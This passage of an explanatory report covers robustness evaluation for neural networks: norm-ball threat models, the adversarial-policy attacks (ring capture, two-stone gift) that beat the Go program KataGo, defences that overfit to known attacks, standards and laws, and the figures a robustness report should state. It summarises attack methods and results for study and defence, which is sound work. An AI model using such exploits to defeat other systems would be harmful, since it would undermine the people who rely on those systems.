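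Worst-case analysis can be useful even when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so they can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails. A search for failures might. A proof that the prediction stays constant throughout a ball also holds for every noise distribution inside the ball, however strongly the errors in different pixels or frames depend on each other. However, the balls for which this can be proved are usually far smaller than the noise.

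The threshold argument has a weakness too, because someone has to choose the threshold and justify the distribution. The strictest tolerance in Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison was 1%, so an input that just meets it fails about once in 100 exposures. That may be fine for sorting holiday photographs, but it is 10,000 times the one in a million in the earlier calculation. The advocates have the better case when nobody attacks the system and engineers know the noise well. If either condition fails, a low p(x) does not measure the main risk.

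### Threats outside the norm ball

A more basic objection applies to both measures when they use a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may make only changes of small norm. They compared these rules with the constraints on real attackers.

| Constraint on the attacker | Example |
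|---|---|
| People must not be able to distinguish the input from the original | No compelling example found |
| The content must survive | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped or refilmed from a television |
| The input must not look suspicious | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards are watching |
| The input must carry a payload | Spam that the sender draws from scratch as an image, or malware that still runs |
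| No constraint | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Only the constraint in the first row resembles a small ball. Gilmer and colleagues' best-known example concerns stop signs, which papers often use to motivate research on small perturbations. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in storms, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that it is worth making a classifier less accurate on ordinary signs to gain robustness to imperceptible changes.

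Norms also measure some changes badly. If a CIFAR-10 image consists of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1. The L2 distance between the two images is about 55, the largest possible at that size, although people would barely notice the shift. A sticker of 5 × 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of the image, but it can change values by up to 1, far outside the usual L∞ ball of radius 8/255.

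Researchers can define robustness for such changes too. Zhang et al. estimate failure probabilities under functional perturbations, which transform the whole image, as a rotation does. For a single rotation, the gap between random and worst-case testing is much smaller because there is only one number to search, whereas in 3,072 dimensions the geometry makes random noise likely to miss adversarial examples. If a network fails at angles between 12 and 13 degrees, and the permitted range is 30 degrees in either direction, 300 random angles will find a failure more than 99% of the time.

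A failure inside a small norm ball is informative because a network that fails under small perturbations also fails under any broader threat model that permits them. This reasoning depends on the attacker controlling individual pixels, which is realistic for an uploaded file but not for a sign photographed by a moving camera. Passing the test does not show that the network can withstand stickers or rotations, and a network that keeps its label across a large ball may be failing to respond to changes that matter.

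### Superhuman Go programs with an exploitable weakness

Go has no perturbation ball, but it clearly shows how high average strength can hide a weakness that a search can find. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it examines possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

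The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 84%. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

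Human amateurs beat the adversary, but it defeats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often this estimate drops only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and used it without a computer to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

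KataGo's strength in ordinary games is analogous to accuracy under random noise, because it reflects the positions that normal play produces. The adversary's win rate, like an attack result, shows that KataGo is at least this exploitable, and a better adversary might win more often.

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from ring positions. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a later network at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against defended networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

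Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of KataGo training, each against a newly strengthened adversary. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, to test whether the vulnerability came from the type of network. They then trained new adversaries against each program. The 27% in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

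| Defended program | Visits per move | Attack | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift of two stones | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Ring | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

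In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other attacks are variations on the ring and look much the same to a human player.

After nine rounds of training against adversaries, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to them. Tests against only those adversaries would have made the defence look successful. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. The defence had overfitted to known attacks, as also happens in image networks.

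The defences had some effect. That adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

It is uncertain how far the case generalises. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable setting for robustness, because the attacker can make only legal moves and the programs play far better than people. In either case, a program's results against ordinary opponents did not predict how it would perform against an opponent that had searched for its errors.

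### What standards and laws ask for

Standards define robustness broadly and leave most of the measurement to the developer. According to the survey of robustness assessment by Wang and colleagues, the 2022 draft standard ISO/IEC 25059 defines it as the degree to which an AI system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". An earlier standard used "ability" instead of "degree", and Wang and colleagues interpret the change as a demand for a measurable quantity. No system could maintain its performance under literally any circumstances, so a developer has to say which ones a test covers.

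Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, a series specifically on neural networks, is a 2021 technical report on methods for assessing their robustness. It concentrates on changes in the input data, such as a change of domain. The 2022 draft of Part 2 defines a domain as the set of possible inputs, characterised by attributes of the environment. This definition suits environmental changes, such as fog or a new camera, better than it suits deliberate attacks. ISO/IEC TR 24028 comes closer to the perturbation ball. Its criterion for classification is that a system should consistently classify known inputs and inputs within a certain range of them.

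Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity once the Act's high-risk duties apply. The article covers errors and faults under robustness, and adversarial examples under cybersecurity, much as the German DIN standard separates safety from security. It doesn't prescribe a norm, a radius or a failure rate. A developer could therefore report accuracy under noise for the robustness requirement, but would need evidence from attacks or proofs for adversarial examples.

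The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning by NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Developers can use it to describe a threat, but it doesn't set a pass mark. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European aviation safety agency, starts from the operating conditions and asks applicants to verify that a model is stable across the conditions it is designed for and robust in adverse ones.

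### The figures a robustness report should state

Since these documents leave so many choices open, a robustness percentage means little unless the report states how it was measured. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work found to be less robust than their inventors had reported. They also suggest checking whether a report gives a higher robustness figure against a stronger attacker, such as one who knows the network's internals, than against a weaker one. If it does, the evaluation is incomplete, because the stronger attacker could have used the weaker one's attack.

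| Figure | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | L2, L∞ or another measure, and the scale of the inputs | An L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10 |
| Radius ε | Its value, why the true label should stay the same within it, and results at other radii | Rankings of networks can change with ε |
| Attack | Name, implementation, loss, number of steps and restarts | A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is |
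| Proof | Method, time limit and share of undecided inputs; for randomized smoothing, also σ, sample count and confidence level | A smoothing certificate doesn't cover the underlying network |
| Noise distribution | Type, size, dependence between pixels and between exposures, and any later processing | JPEG compression after adding noise can change accuracy by tens of points |
| Tolerance τ | Its value and the expected number of exposures | A tolerance of 1% allows about 100 failures in 10,000 exposures |
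| Sample size | Number of inputs, noisy copies per input and failures, with a confidence interval | 10,000 copies without a failure still allow a p(x) of 0.0003 |
| Denominator | All test inputs or only those classified correctly, together with clean accuracy | The same 60 robust inputs are 60% of 100 inputs but 66.7% of the 90 classified correctly |
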